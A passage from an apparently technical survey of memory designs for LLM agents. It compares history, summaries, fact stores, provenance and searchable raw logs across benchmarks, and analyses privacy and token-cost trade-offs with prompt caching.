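Keeping only the current value can cause errors later. Suppose the restaurant cancels 19 June, and Ruth tells her agent to go back to the original date. A memory that holds only "19 June" was correct until then, but it doesn't contain the date she now needs. Zhang (2026), in *Correct Now, Insufficient Later*, built 24 pairs of artificial event logs on this principle. The correct answer to a question is the same for both logs in a pair, but differs once the same event is added to each. If the agent stores the same memory for both logs, it is bound to get one of them wrong after that event.

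With a DeepSeek model as the reader, the results out of 96 were:

| What the memory keeps | Correct now | Correct after the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values only | 96 | 32 |
| Older values, but no record of cancellations | 95 | 79 |
| Older values and cancellations | 96 | 96 |
| Structured notes written by a model | 76 | 62 |

A memory needs a record of cancellations because an old message can arrive twice. Without that record, the second copy restores the cancelled entry. With GLM-5.2 as the reader, the memory of latest values scored higher than the fullest memory on current questions (84 against 78) but far lower after the next event (23 against 82). Testing only current questions would therefore have favored the memory of latest values, despite its much worse performance after the next event.

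Zhang's study is a small synthetic pilot. The program that got the perfect score was written by hand and reads tidy event records, and renaming the identifiers broke it in one kind of case. The model-written notes are closer to what a working agent would have, and some answers were missing from them even though Zhang had explicitly asked for old versions and cancellations.

An update can also miss conclusions that the agent drew from the old fact. If Ruth's agent had noted that the guests needed taxis on 12 June, changing the dinner's date would leave that note unchanged. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions. Agents answered 90.7% correctly when the source fact was right but an outdated conclusion remained, and 99.6% when the program had also removed the conclusion.

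### What provenance can repair

In a store that keeps provenance, Ruth's deposit might look like this:

> Colin's dinner, deposit: $400
> Source: Ruth, 14 March, turn 3, "I've paid them $400 to hold the table"

Comparing a distorted amount with the quotation would reveal the error, and the speaker and turn number help catch a wrong attribution. The date lets a program prefer a newer value over an older one. If the agent also records which facts led to a conclusion, the program can find the taxi note that depends on the dinner when the dinner moves. All this is harder with a summary, because one sentence may draw on several messages and every rewrite has to preserve their sources.

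Provenance doesn't help when the needed fact was never stored. Every fact in An's store came with its quotation and a turn number. But of the 42 questions that the agent answered correctly from chunks and incorrectly from facts, a judge model rated only 2 as answerable from any stored fact.

A source link doesn't make a stored statement true. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that, in its design, every stored state leads back to the original observation, but the proof holds even if the model misread that observation. Someone still has to follow the link and check the stored state against the observation.

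An agent can compare a memory with the original text only while it still has that text. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered entries in an agent's memory partway through tasks that the agent had completed without the alterations. While the conversation history was still in the prompt, the agent could in principle notice that an altered entry conflicted with it, but did not do so reliably. After the agent cleared the history, it never recovered from an altered fact.

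Agents may also fail to check where a memory came from, even when a record is available. In *Stale constraints in inherited agent memory*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents a memory containing a constraint that someone had since withdrawn, and let them check two records before acting. Most never looked at the record that showed where the constraint had come from.

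## Keeping the original record behind the compressed memory

An agent needs the original text to check a doubtful memory, and that text usually still exists somewhere, as it does in Pi's session file. Several designs therefore keep a short text in the prompt and the full record outside it, with a search tool or links that lead from the short text to the full record.

With such a design, Ruth's agent could work from its May summary, see that the size of the deposit is missing, search the record for "deposit" and find her message from March. But the agent may not notice the gap, may search for the wrong word, or may stop before it reaches the right message.

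### Two early designs

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. MemGPT keeps a running summary, a searchable database of older messages, and a notepad of key facts that stays in the prompt. When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the program warns the model to save what it will need before the oldest messages leave the prompt.

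The MemGPT paper tested GPT-4 on questions about five earlier chat sessions between two people. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the sessions and 92.5% when it used MemGPT to search the messages. The comparison favors MemGPT because five sessions of about a dozen messages each would have fit in GPT-4's context window, which the paper estimates could hold 140 messages. The model with the summary was also told to reply "NO ANSWER" if it lacked the information, while MemGPT was told to give its best guess.

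*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReadAgent, which works more like a table of contents. A model divides a document into pages at natural breaks and shortens each page to a gist, labelled with its page number. To answer a question, the model reads all the gists, picks a few pages, and reads those in full in place of their gists. On a set of books averaging 71,000 words, a judge model rated ReadAgent's answers 13% higher than those of the best retrieval baseline. On articles short enough to fit in the window, ReadAgent also did better than reading the whole article. However, all the gists have to fit in the prompt, which limits how long the record can grow.

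MemGPT has to think of search words, while ReadAgent only has to choose a page number. Later designs have developed both approaches.

### Facts beside the original text

The simplest way to keep the original is to store it next to the extracted facts. An did this in the system from the main ablation:

| What the store holds | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim chunks | 43.9% | 67.4% |
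| Verbatim chunks and extracted facts | 42.5% | 64.6% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% | 45.4% |

The combined store did slightly worse than chunks alone on both benchmarks, though the differences could be due to chance. The ablation therefore hurt performance because it discarded the text. Adding the facts may have done some harm by displacing chunks from the prompt, since the model reads only the 15 best entries of either kind.

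Facts had an advantage over chunks only on unanswerable questions, and the combined store kept only part of it. In a later batch of runs, the agent declined to answer 4.7% of these questions with chunks alone, 7.0% with both and 10.3% with facts alone.

Wu and colleagues gained from extracted facts only by using them as extra search keys. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but together they suggest that facts are more useful for finding a passage than for replacing it.

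### Searching a plain log

In GrepMem, from Yang and colleagues, the agent summarises its context as in SUPO, the method that trains an agent to write its own summaries. The program running the agent also appends every message, tool call, tool output and summary to a plain text file. After the agent first summarises its context, it gains a tool that searches this file for a pattern and returns the matching lines, each labelled with the turn it came from. GrepMem needs no extracted facts or embeddings.

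The name comes from grep, an old command-line program that does the same job. A pattern can be a single word or a regular expression, which is a notation for describing text. For example, "deposit|paid" matches any line that contains either word. The tool can also count matching lines without showing them.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, separately under five strategies, with the same training recipe and a context window of 32,768 tokens. One agent kept its full history and stopped when the window was full. Another masked its oldest tool outputs, replacing them with placeholders. The other three used SUPO's summaries, a MemGPT-style memory and GrepMem, respectively.

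The tests were of three kinds. In the research test, the agent had to answer three hard search questions in one session. AMA-Bench asks about recorded runs of other agents, which the agent either searched as a file with the questions in hand or read in pieces before seeing the questions. ContextBench feeds the agent up to 968,000 tokens of records and then asks for exact values, or for particular lines and counts in service logs. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training:

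| Strategy | Research | AMA-Bench, questions first | AMA-Bench, questions last | ContextBench values | ContextBench logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.0 → 0.2 | 22.4 → 38.3 | 26.2 → 26.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Masking | 18.6 → 34.8 | 42.3 → 44.5 | 42.1 → 44.9 | 13.3 → 20.7 | 5.5 → 6.6 |
| Summaries (SUPO) | 45.2 → 38.1 | 45.5 → 45.5 | 41.7 → 45.2 | 10.9 → 13.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 |
| MemGPT-style | 34.4 → 39.9 | 45.4 → 46.4 | 46.1 → 45.4 | 95.8 → 99.9 | 48.9 → 50.0 |
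| GrepMem | 40.9 → 46.9 | 46.9 → 46.3 | 45.8 → 46.1 | 93.9 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 95.3 |

The gap on ContextBench is very large, but the benchmark is close to an ideal test for pattern search. Every stored value ends in a code that the answer must include, so a paraphrase gets no credit. Some of the log questions require counting the lines that meet a condition, which the tool can do. About 15% of the training episodes were streams of the same kind. The MemGPT-style agent was also nearly perfect on exact values. It probably did worse on the logs because its search counted whole messages instead of lines.

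When the agent saw AMA-Bench's questions last, it could not know what to keep, as on ContextBench. GrepMem still beat summaries by only 0.9 points, within the margin of error, and used 2.3 times as many tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that many of these questions are about causes or changes of state, which summaries can preserve. There was also little to recover, because 124 of the 189 records fit in the window. The value of a full log therefore depends on whether the questions need details that a summary drops.

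GrepMem may well help with research, but probably by less than its 8.8-point lead over summaries after training. Before training, the summarising agent was ahead, with 45.2% against 40.9%. Training lowered the summariser's score to 38.1%, so the trained GrepMem beat the untrained summariser by only 1.7 points. Scores also moved by several points between checkpoints, and the summariser had reached 42.9% at the checkpoint before the reported one.

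Pattern search also requires the agent to guess the original wording. If Ruth wrote "let's make it the 19th instead", a search for "moved" or "postponed" would miss her message. The tool lists matches from oldest to newest, ten at a time, so if a value has changed often, the first page may hold only outdated values. The agent has to page to the end to be sure it has the current one.

### From a summary back to its source

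An agent can avoid guessing words if each summary has a link to the text it came from. TierMem, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Lossy to Verified*, divides the history into pages of about 1,000 tokens, stores them unchanged, and writes short summaries linked to each page. A question then goes through these steps:

1. The program searches the summaries for the best matches.
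2. A small model called the router decides whether the matches are enough to answer the question.
3. If they are, the agent answers from them.
4. If not, the agent reads the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the other pages for up to three rounds.

In one LoCoMo conversation, someone asks which books Joanna has recommended to Nate. The summaries mention a fantasy series but not its title, so the router sends the agent to the original pages.

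Zhu and colleagues compared the router with agents that read only summaries or always used the original pages. The token counts include the router's own reading:

| What the agent reads | LoCoMo accuracy | Input tokens per question | LongMemEval accuracy | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
| Summaries, then pages if the router asks | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
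| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

The router recovered about four-fifths of what the summaries had lost on LoCoMo and a little over half on LongMemEval. Zhu and colleagues report that it cut input tokens on LoCoMo by 54.1%, but that figure excludes the tokens the router itself reads. When those are counted, the reduction is 46% on LoCoMo and 33% on LongMemEval.

The links themselves were useful. On questions that the router sent to the original pages, accuracy was 81.7% when the agent began with the linked pages and 77.5% when it had to search all the original pages by keyword.

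TierMem can also write what it finds back into the summaries, with a link to the source. If Ruth asked about the deposit once, the summary would then include the $400. Zhu and colleagues tested this by asking the same 1,540 questions three times. The number answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, while overall accuracy stayed at about 85%. Because the questions were identical each time, the test shows that the memory can adapt to repeated questions, but not that it gets better at new ones.

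### From chat to agents' own records

Most of these systems were designed for conversation. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, tested how well such designs carry over to other material. They compared eight approaches, one of which simply put the full history in the prompt, with DCI-Lite, a tool that lets the agent search and read raw text files. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers. The middle column below averages three sets of questions about agents' own records, from a household game, web browsing and database work:

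| Memory | Chat (LoCoMo) | Agents' records | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 61.5% | 35.4% | 58.0% |
| DCI-Lite | 45.0% | 31.6% | 87.5% |
| Mem-T | 66.5% | 22.7% | 63.5% |
| AMA-Agent | 54.5% | 21.3% | 78.0% |
| HippoRAG | 58.0% | 20.8% | 83.5% |
| PlugMem | 53.0% | 19.9% | 63.5% |
| MemRL | 47.5% | 18.0% | 62.0% |
| LightMem | 62.0% | 16.8% | 78.5% |
| SimpleMem | 56.5% | 13.4% | 70.5% |

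The specialised systems did not carry over well from chat to agents' records. Mem-T and LightMem scored highest on chat, but on agents' records all seven systems scored below the full history, most of them far below. DCI-Lite scored lowest on chat but highest of the seven on agents' records.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a strong model check whether the answers to 60 questions about agents' records were still anywhere in each store. The answer was there for 10% of the questions with HippoRAG and 35% with SimpleMem, so these systems had lost most answers when they wrote the records to memory. One question asked how many times an agent had scrolled before it went back from a product page at a certain step. HippoRAG stores relations between named things, so it has no place for the scroll count or for the step at which the agent went back.

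PlugMem, which also keeps the raw record, had the answer to 98% of the questions in storage but answered only about 20% correctly. Its search returns a short note, and if the note lacks the needed detail, the model cannot search again for it. Keeping the original record therefore helps little without a good way to read it.

In AutoMEM, Chen and colleagues' own system, the agent can search the raw text by pattern, read a particular record, load a short history in full, or query an index of summaries. After each step, a judge model checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the judge identifies what is missing and the agent tries again.

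AutoMEM scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, 22.3 points above DCI-Lite and about the same as Mem-T. It also had the best average rank across all the tests. A faster version, which made a single pass without the judge and could not load the full history, scored 63.5%.

The index helped most on chat because about 61% of the LoCoMo questions could not be answered from any single piece of text that a simple search returned. This share was 10% or less on the household and database records. An agent that keeps the original may still benefit from summaries or facts as an index when answers are scattered across the text, as Ruth's are.

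Better recall did not help much when the agent had to act. In the household game itself, agents with memory systems succeeded in 32–43% of tasks, compared with 47% for agents without one. A sheet of rules that Chen and colleagues distilled from expert play raised success to 72%, so the agents mainly lacked knowledge of how to play.

### Noticing that something is missing

An agent consults the original only if something prompts it to. TierMem uses a router to decide, for each question, whether the agent should do so, with mixed results. On LoCoMo, the original pages could answer about 237 questions that the summaries could not. The router sent 71.7% of these, or about 170, to the original pages and let the agent answer the other 67 from inadequate summaries. It also sent about 430 other questions to the original pages, where the extra reading was unnecessary or did not help. GPT-4.1-mini,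 a larger model that Zhu and colleagues had not trained for routing, sent 76.4% of the 237 questions to the original pages when used as the router, and overall accuracy was the same.

Yao and colleagues found recovery harder in their tool-use test, whose questions ask for exact identifiers such as order numbers. They cut each record to 25% of its tokens and replaced each dropped part with a line of its most informative words. Before accepting an answer, they asked the model how likely the text was to contain the needed information. If the probability was below one half, a program fetched the dropped parts that best matched the question's words, up to a quarter of the full record, and the model answered again.

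This reached 69.1% accuracy on later questions, compared with 88.8% for the full record, and used 2% more tokens. (The 88.8% averages over questions instead of records, so it differs slightly from the 91.0% reported earlier for the same test.) Yao and colleagues had predicted at least 95% of the full record's accuracy for at most 60% of its tokens. Changing the threshold made little difference. Replacing each dropped part with only a marker left more room for complete parts and raised accuracy slightly, to 72.6%.

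The model was only moderately good at noticing gaps. Given one question whose identifier was gone and one whose identifier remained, it rated the first as less answerable about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yao and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to the choice of what to fetch. An order number rarely shares words with a question about it, so word matching is of little help, and the program had only one try. An agent that writes its own searches and can repeat them, as in GrepMem, might do better. Still, these records are closer to everyday agent work than ContextBench's streams are, so I take the result as a warning that keeping the original does not guarantee easy recovery.

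On the short MultiRC paragraphs, Yao and colleagues let the model reread the full text for the quarter of the later questions it judged least answerable. Accuracy rose from 67% to 74%, still well below the 89% it reached with the full text for every question. Rereading for a random quarter of the questions gave most of the same gain, so choosing them by the model's own judgment added little.

Agents can also end a search too early. Packer and colleagues observed that MemGPT often stopped paging through results before it reached the document it needed.

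Another approach puts more of the history in view, so that the agent has less need to notice gaps. *REMORY* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds up to 4,096 learned vectors after the summary. A language model converts every token into a vector before processing it, and these extra vectors take the same form but correspond to no words. A separate network of one to two billion parameters produces them from the history and the summary, while the agent's own model stays unchanged. The network is trained to produce vectors that lead the agent's model to predict the same next words as it would with the full history, much as Jiang and colleagues trained their summariser.

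The first test, SummHay, asks a model to draw insights from a large collection of documents and cite the sources. The joint score combines coverage of the insights with accuracy of the citations:

| What the model reads | Input length (tokens or vectors) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Full documents | 96,872 | 43.4 |
| Summary | 1,393 | 39.8 |
| Summary and more text, up to REMORY's length | up to 5,024 | 39.8 |
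| Summary and REMORY's vectors | 5,024 | 43.4 |

The vectors matched the full documents on this score with 5.2% of the input length, while the same amount of extra text did not help. The 3.6-point gain is uncertain because the test has only 92 questions and the margin of error is 0.7 to 6.2 points. Nearly all of the gain came from better citations.

In the agent tests, both versions of the agent could search the exact history, so the comparison shows whether the vectors help when the original is already available. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 35.5% to 45.3% on AutomationBench, a set of office workflows, and from 33.4% to 41.0% on professional tasks, averaged over five runs each. It gained 3.0 points on BrowseComp and 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, where the gain was four tasks out of 89 in a single run. GLM-5.3-Flash, a stronger model, gained 4.1 and 3.3 points on the same two tests.

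On those two tests, agents with the vectors also got the same output twice from the same tool 18–30% less often. Agents with only a summary and a searchable record were evidently repeating work when they could have looked up the results.

However, people cannot read the vectors, so users cannot check them for mistakes as they could a summary. The vectors also work with only one model. Xia and colleagues trained separate networks for Qwen and GLM, and an agent that switched to a new model would need another network.

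None of these methods works well when the agent has forgotten an instruction, because it has no reason to search for it. A permanent list like Wang and colleagues' is safer.

### The privacy burden of a full record

Ruth's conversation includes Amir's diet, which may be medical information, and the date of a teenager's graduation. If the agent opened the restaurant's booking page, the log may also hold a phone number or part of a card number. A full log keeps all these details until it is deleted, including many that a summary would drop by accident, and anyone who gains access to the log can search it.

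Yang and colleagues note that complete histories may contain sensitive information. They recommend access controls and rules on how long to keep data, though they add that other memory systems have the same problem. Yao and colleagues likewise warn that keeping a full record means meeting the privacy and retention obligations that apply to its contents.

Deletion is harder than either recommendation suggests. If Amir asked Ruth to have his details removed, the program would have to find every mention of him in the log, including messages that call him only "he", and then every summary and fact drawn from those messages. Links like TierMem's would help find the summaries, but its log is designed never to change, so deletion would require an exception. REMORY's vectors cannot be searched for a name, so the program would have to rebuild them from the edited history.

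A simple compromise is to delete the raw log after a fixed period and keep only the summaries and facts. Links to the deleted pages would then break, and the agent would again depend on what the summariser kept. GrepMem and TierMem never delete pages from their logs, so their results do not measure how much accuracy an agent would lose once its oldest pages expired.

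## What each design costs

Nearly all of an agent's bill comes from the tokens its language model reads and writes, and providers charge three prices for them. New input costs the standard rate, output costs several times as much, and recently processed input costs much less.

That last discount comes from prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation for the shared part. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), this can cut the price of that part to about a tenth and the delay by up to 80%. If any of the earlier text changes, the provider must process everything after the change again. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

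Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, combine the three prices in one formula, with one fresh input token as the unit:

cost = *U* + *cC* + *oO*

*U*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens. *c* and *o* are the prices of cached input and output tokens relative to fresh input, so *c* is 0.1 if cached tokens cost a tenth as much.

### A formula for each design

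Suppose an agent works for *T* turns and each turn adds *n* tokens. If it keeps the full history, it pays for each token once as fresh input and again, at the cached price, on every later turn:

full history: *nT* + *cnT*(*T* − 1)/2

Without caching, *c* is 1. Caching shrinks the second term, but that term still grows with the square of *T*.

With a running summary, the prompt grows from *s* tokens to a limit *L*, and then the agent compacts it. This happens about *K* = *nT*/(*L* − *s*) times. Each time, the summariser reads *h* tokens and writes *m*:

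summary: *T*(*n* + *c*(*s* + *L*)/2) + *K*((1 − *c*)*s* + *h* + *om*)

The first part covers the agent's ordinary reading, and the second is the cost of compacting. The term (1 − *c*)*s* appears because the shortened prompt no longer matches the cached one, so the model has to process it from scratch. Both parts grow in proportion to *T*.

With a store of facts, the extractor reads *x* tokens and writes *f* tokens every turn, and the agent reads *r* tokens for each of *Q* questions:

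store: *T*(*x* + *of*) + *Qr*

This also grows in a straight line, but the agent pays for extraction even if nobody ever asks about the facts.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions and each exchange adds 2,000 tokens, so the history reaches 400,000. The model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Zhang and colleagues list as the price of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The cost of writing the answers is left out because it is roughly the same for every design. The two compressed memories work as follows:

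- **Summary:** The agent compacts its prompt at 100,000 tokens, down to a 4,000-token summary and 16,000 tokens of recent messages. It does this four times, and the summariser reads 84,000 tokens each time at full price.
- **Store:** After each exchange, the extractor reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300. To answer, the model reads 4,000 tokens, half of them retrieved facts.

| Design | No caching | Cached input at a tenth of the price | Cached input at a fortieth |
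|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | $120.60 | $13.14 | $4.19 |
| Running summary | $35.45 | $5.96 | $3.51 |
| Fact store | $5.10 | $5.10 | $5.10 |

Without caching, the full history costs 24 times as much as the store. When cached text is billed at a tenth of the input price, the full history costs 2.6 times as much, and at a fortieth, the store is the most expensive of the three designs. The store gains almost nothing from caching because it retrieves different facts for each question. All three columns are realistic. Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the input price for cached text, but a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1.

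Longer histories favour the compressed designs. Over 400 turns, with cached input priced at a tenth of the normal input rate, the full history would cost $50.28, the summary $12.53 and the store $10.20.

The figures in the right column also depend on how often the agent is used. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes or an hour, and writing to it costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price. A programming agent that calls a tool every few seconds will nearly always find its history in the cache. Ruth goes weeks between messages to her agent, so she would pay full price each time she came back. A programming agent could not work from retrieved facts alone, though, and keeping 16,000 tokens of recent steps in the prompt would add about $9 to the store's cost at full price.

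### When shortening the prompt costs more

Cached tokens are cheap, but a long-running agent reads a great many of them. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that their share of the total cost grew with context length, from 13% to 53% in one set of recorded runs and from 30% to 73% in another. Removing old text lowers that cost on every later request, but the model must then reprocess whatever followed the removed text. Yang and colleagues give a rule for when removal pays:

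*RcB* > (1 − *c*)*S*

If an agent deletes a 1,000-token tool output that has 5,000 tokens after it in the prompt, and cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, each later request saves the equivalent of 100 fresh tokens. But the deletion breaks the cache, so the next request has to process the 5,000 tokens at full price, which adds the equivalent of 4,500 fresh tokens. The deletion therefore saves money only if the agent makes more than 45 further requests.

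They then ran programming agents on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with and without summaries. The table shows how much summarising changed the total cost:

| Model | Cached input at a tenth of the price | No discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | +22% | −14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | +28% | +3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −19% | −53% |

These runs were short. Without summaries or a discount, the agent with Qwen3.6-27B used the equivalent of about 900,000 fresh tokens per task, compared with 40 million in the worked example. Summaries could therefore save little repeated reading, and the calls to write them added 22,000 fresh tokens per task. Summaries cost the least with Qwen3.8-27B, but that agent's bug-fix rate was 7.8 points lower with them.

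The rule assumes that the agent behaves the same after the deletion, but it may not. In one test, an agent that had lost old tool outputs took 116 steps on average instead of 92, and cost 9.6% more even though the program removed text only when the rule favoured it.

Compacting too often is also expensive. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and had it summarize its context at different token limits. A task cost $0.40 with the full context, $0.24 when the agent compacted at 32,000 tokens, $0.26 at 16,000 and $0.60 at 8,000. The 8,000-token limit also had the lowest success rate, 43% compared with 59% for the full context.

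*Parsing the Stream* (2026) describes a case where caching made the full context cheaper than a shorter one. Over a chain of 60 steps, the full context cost $2.03 without caching and $0.37 with it. The shorter context, which a program rebuilt every five steps, cost $0.74 without caching and $0.66 with it, because each rebuild broke the cache. The agent with the shorter context was still more reliable.

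SumOne, the small summarising model from Zhang and colleagues, looks much cheaper than the full history, but the prices leave out cache discounts:

| What replaces the older history | Cost per DeepSearchQA question | Cost per SWE-bench Verified task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full history kept) | $0.170 | $0.286 |
| The working agent's own summary | $0.044 | $0.082 |
| SumOne's summary | $0.038 | $0.071 |

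Most of the saving compared with keeping the full history comes from repeated input, which caching discounts, so the real saving would be smaller. The comparison between the two summarisers is fairer. SumOne cut the cost of summarising a SWE-bench task from $0.013 to $0.001, and the total cost by about 13%.

### Facts against the full history

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) is the most direct study of what a fact store costs. It compares Mem0's open-source software, with GPT-5-nano extracting the facts and GPT-5-mini answering from the 20 best matches, with giving GPT-5-mini the whole conversation. GPT-5-mini was far more accurate with the whole conversation on LongMemEval (82% against 49%) and LoCoMo (93% against 58%). The gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether an assistant remembers a user's stable traits and preferences.

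They then calculated the cost of asking repeated questions about one LongMemEval conversation of about 100,000 tokens, with cached input at a tenth of the price:

| Questions asked | Fact store | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045 | $0.027 |
| 5 | $0.050 | $0.041 |
| 10 | $0.057 | $0.059 |
| 20 | $0.070 | $0.095 |

The store becomes cheaper than rereading the conversation at the tenth question. The conversation's length has little effect on the break-even point, which is 13 questions at 30,000 tokens and 9 at 500,000, because longer conversations cost more to reread but also more to extract facts from.

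The break-even point depends far more on the cache. By the same figures, the store would be cheaper from the second question if the cache had always expired, but only from about the fiftieth if cached input cost a fortieth of the normal price. A cheaper extractor would also make the store break even sooner, since GPT-5-nano wrote about 83,000 tokens per conversation, presumably mostly reasoning, to produce under 4,000 tokens of stored facts.

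The calculation treats the conversation as finished before the first question. In real use, each new message adds to both bills.

### The 252-fold saving

Zahn and Chana report a much larger saving. With 7,000 facts, they put the cost of a question at $0.57 when all the facts are in the prompt and $0.002 with their key-value store, a ratio of 252. The prompt with all the facts is about 189,000 tokens, which costs $0.57 at the full input price of $3 per million, so they did not count caching.

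This prompt is close to ideal for caching because the facts stay the same and only the question at the end changes. With cached input at a tenth of the normal price, a question would cost about $0.057, or 25 times as much as with the store. Extracting 1,000 facts costs $0.36, which the store recovers in about five questions by the paper's estimate. Compared with a cached prompt, it would take about 60.

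Zahn and Chana assume 25,000 questions a year, or about one every nine minutes over a ten-hour day. A five-minute cache would often expire between questions, but an hour-long one would usually last.

The ratio also compares the store with the full list of facts, not with a summary. Reading the 3,000-character summary, which is about 750 tokens, would cost about $0.002, the same as using the store. The reason to choose the store over a summary is therefore accuracy, not the cost per question.

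### Cost per correct answer

A cheap answer is a poor bargain if it is often wrong. Dividing the cost per question by the accuracy gives the cost per correct answer. An measured both on 699 LoCoMo questions, with GPT-4o answering:

| What the store holds | Total cost | Cost per 1,000 questions | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | $2.33 | $3.33 | $11.90 |
| Verbatim chunks | $3.84 | $5.49 | $12.50 |

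Chunks cost 65% more per question because they are longer and lead to wordier answers. They also produced 57% more correct answers, so the cost per correct answer is nearly the same. An's rolling summary cost $2.41 but produced only about 40 correct answers, or roughly $60 per 1,000 correct answers. That summary did unusually badly, so the figure is weak evidence about summaries in general.

The ranking also depends on the model that answers. At GPT-4o mini's prices, the whole run would cost $0.27 with facts and $0.23 with chunks, because extraction would still cost $0.13 while reading would become much cheaper. Chunks would then be cheaper and more accurate.

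Cost per correct answer doesn't include the harm from wrong answers. For An, using chunks instead of facts cost an extra 0.2 cents per question and raised accuracy by 15.9 points. If each wrong answer causes the user more than about 1.4 cents' worth of lost time or trouble, chunks are the better choice.

The same adjustment changes Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's result. If accuracy on every question matched the LongMemEval average, the fact store would become cheaper per correct answer at about the 37th question instead of the tenth.

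### Paying for compaction in advance

Compaction costs money up front and saves it on later questions. The selector that Yao and colleagues tested uses a model to decide whether each sentence is needed for the known question. On LoCoMo, this took about 180,000 input tokens per conversation and saved about 16,500 on each later question, so it broke even after 11 questions. It broke even after 7.8 questions on FEVER and 6.6 on the clinical-trial articles.

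Each article had only 3.7 later questions on average, so compacting the articles cost 55% more than rereading them in full. LoCoMo had about 150 later questions per conversation, and compaction cut its input by two-thirds.

These counts cover only input tokens and leave out caching. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price for both versions of the text, and the selector got no discount, the break-even point on LoCoMo would rise from 11 questions to about 110. Letting the agent check whether the shortened text is sufficient, and reread the original for a quarter of the questions, also raised the break-even point on FEVER from 7.8 questions to 119.

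### Delay

The designs also differ in when they write to memory. A system with a key-value store can extract facts after the agent replies, so the user doesn't wait, but a fact may be missing if the next question arrives too soon. A summary is quick to read, but an agent that compacts its context mid-task usually has to stop until the summary is finished.

Looking up facts also takes time. An measured about 2.4 seconds per question to search and rerank facts, in a run with an unusually deep search, and 0.3 seconds for a simpler search over chunks. GPT-4o then took about 2.5 seconds to answer in either case. Reading a very long history can take much longer. Chhikara and colleagues found that Mem0's 95th-percentile response time, within which 95% of answers arrive, was 91% lower than that of reading the whole LoCoMo conversation.
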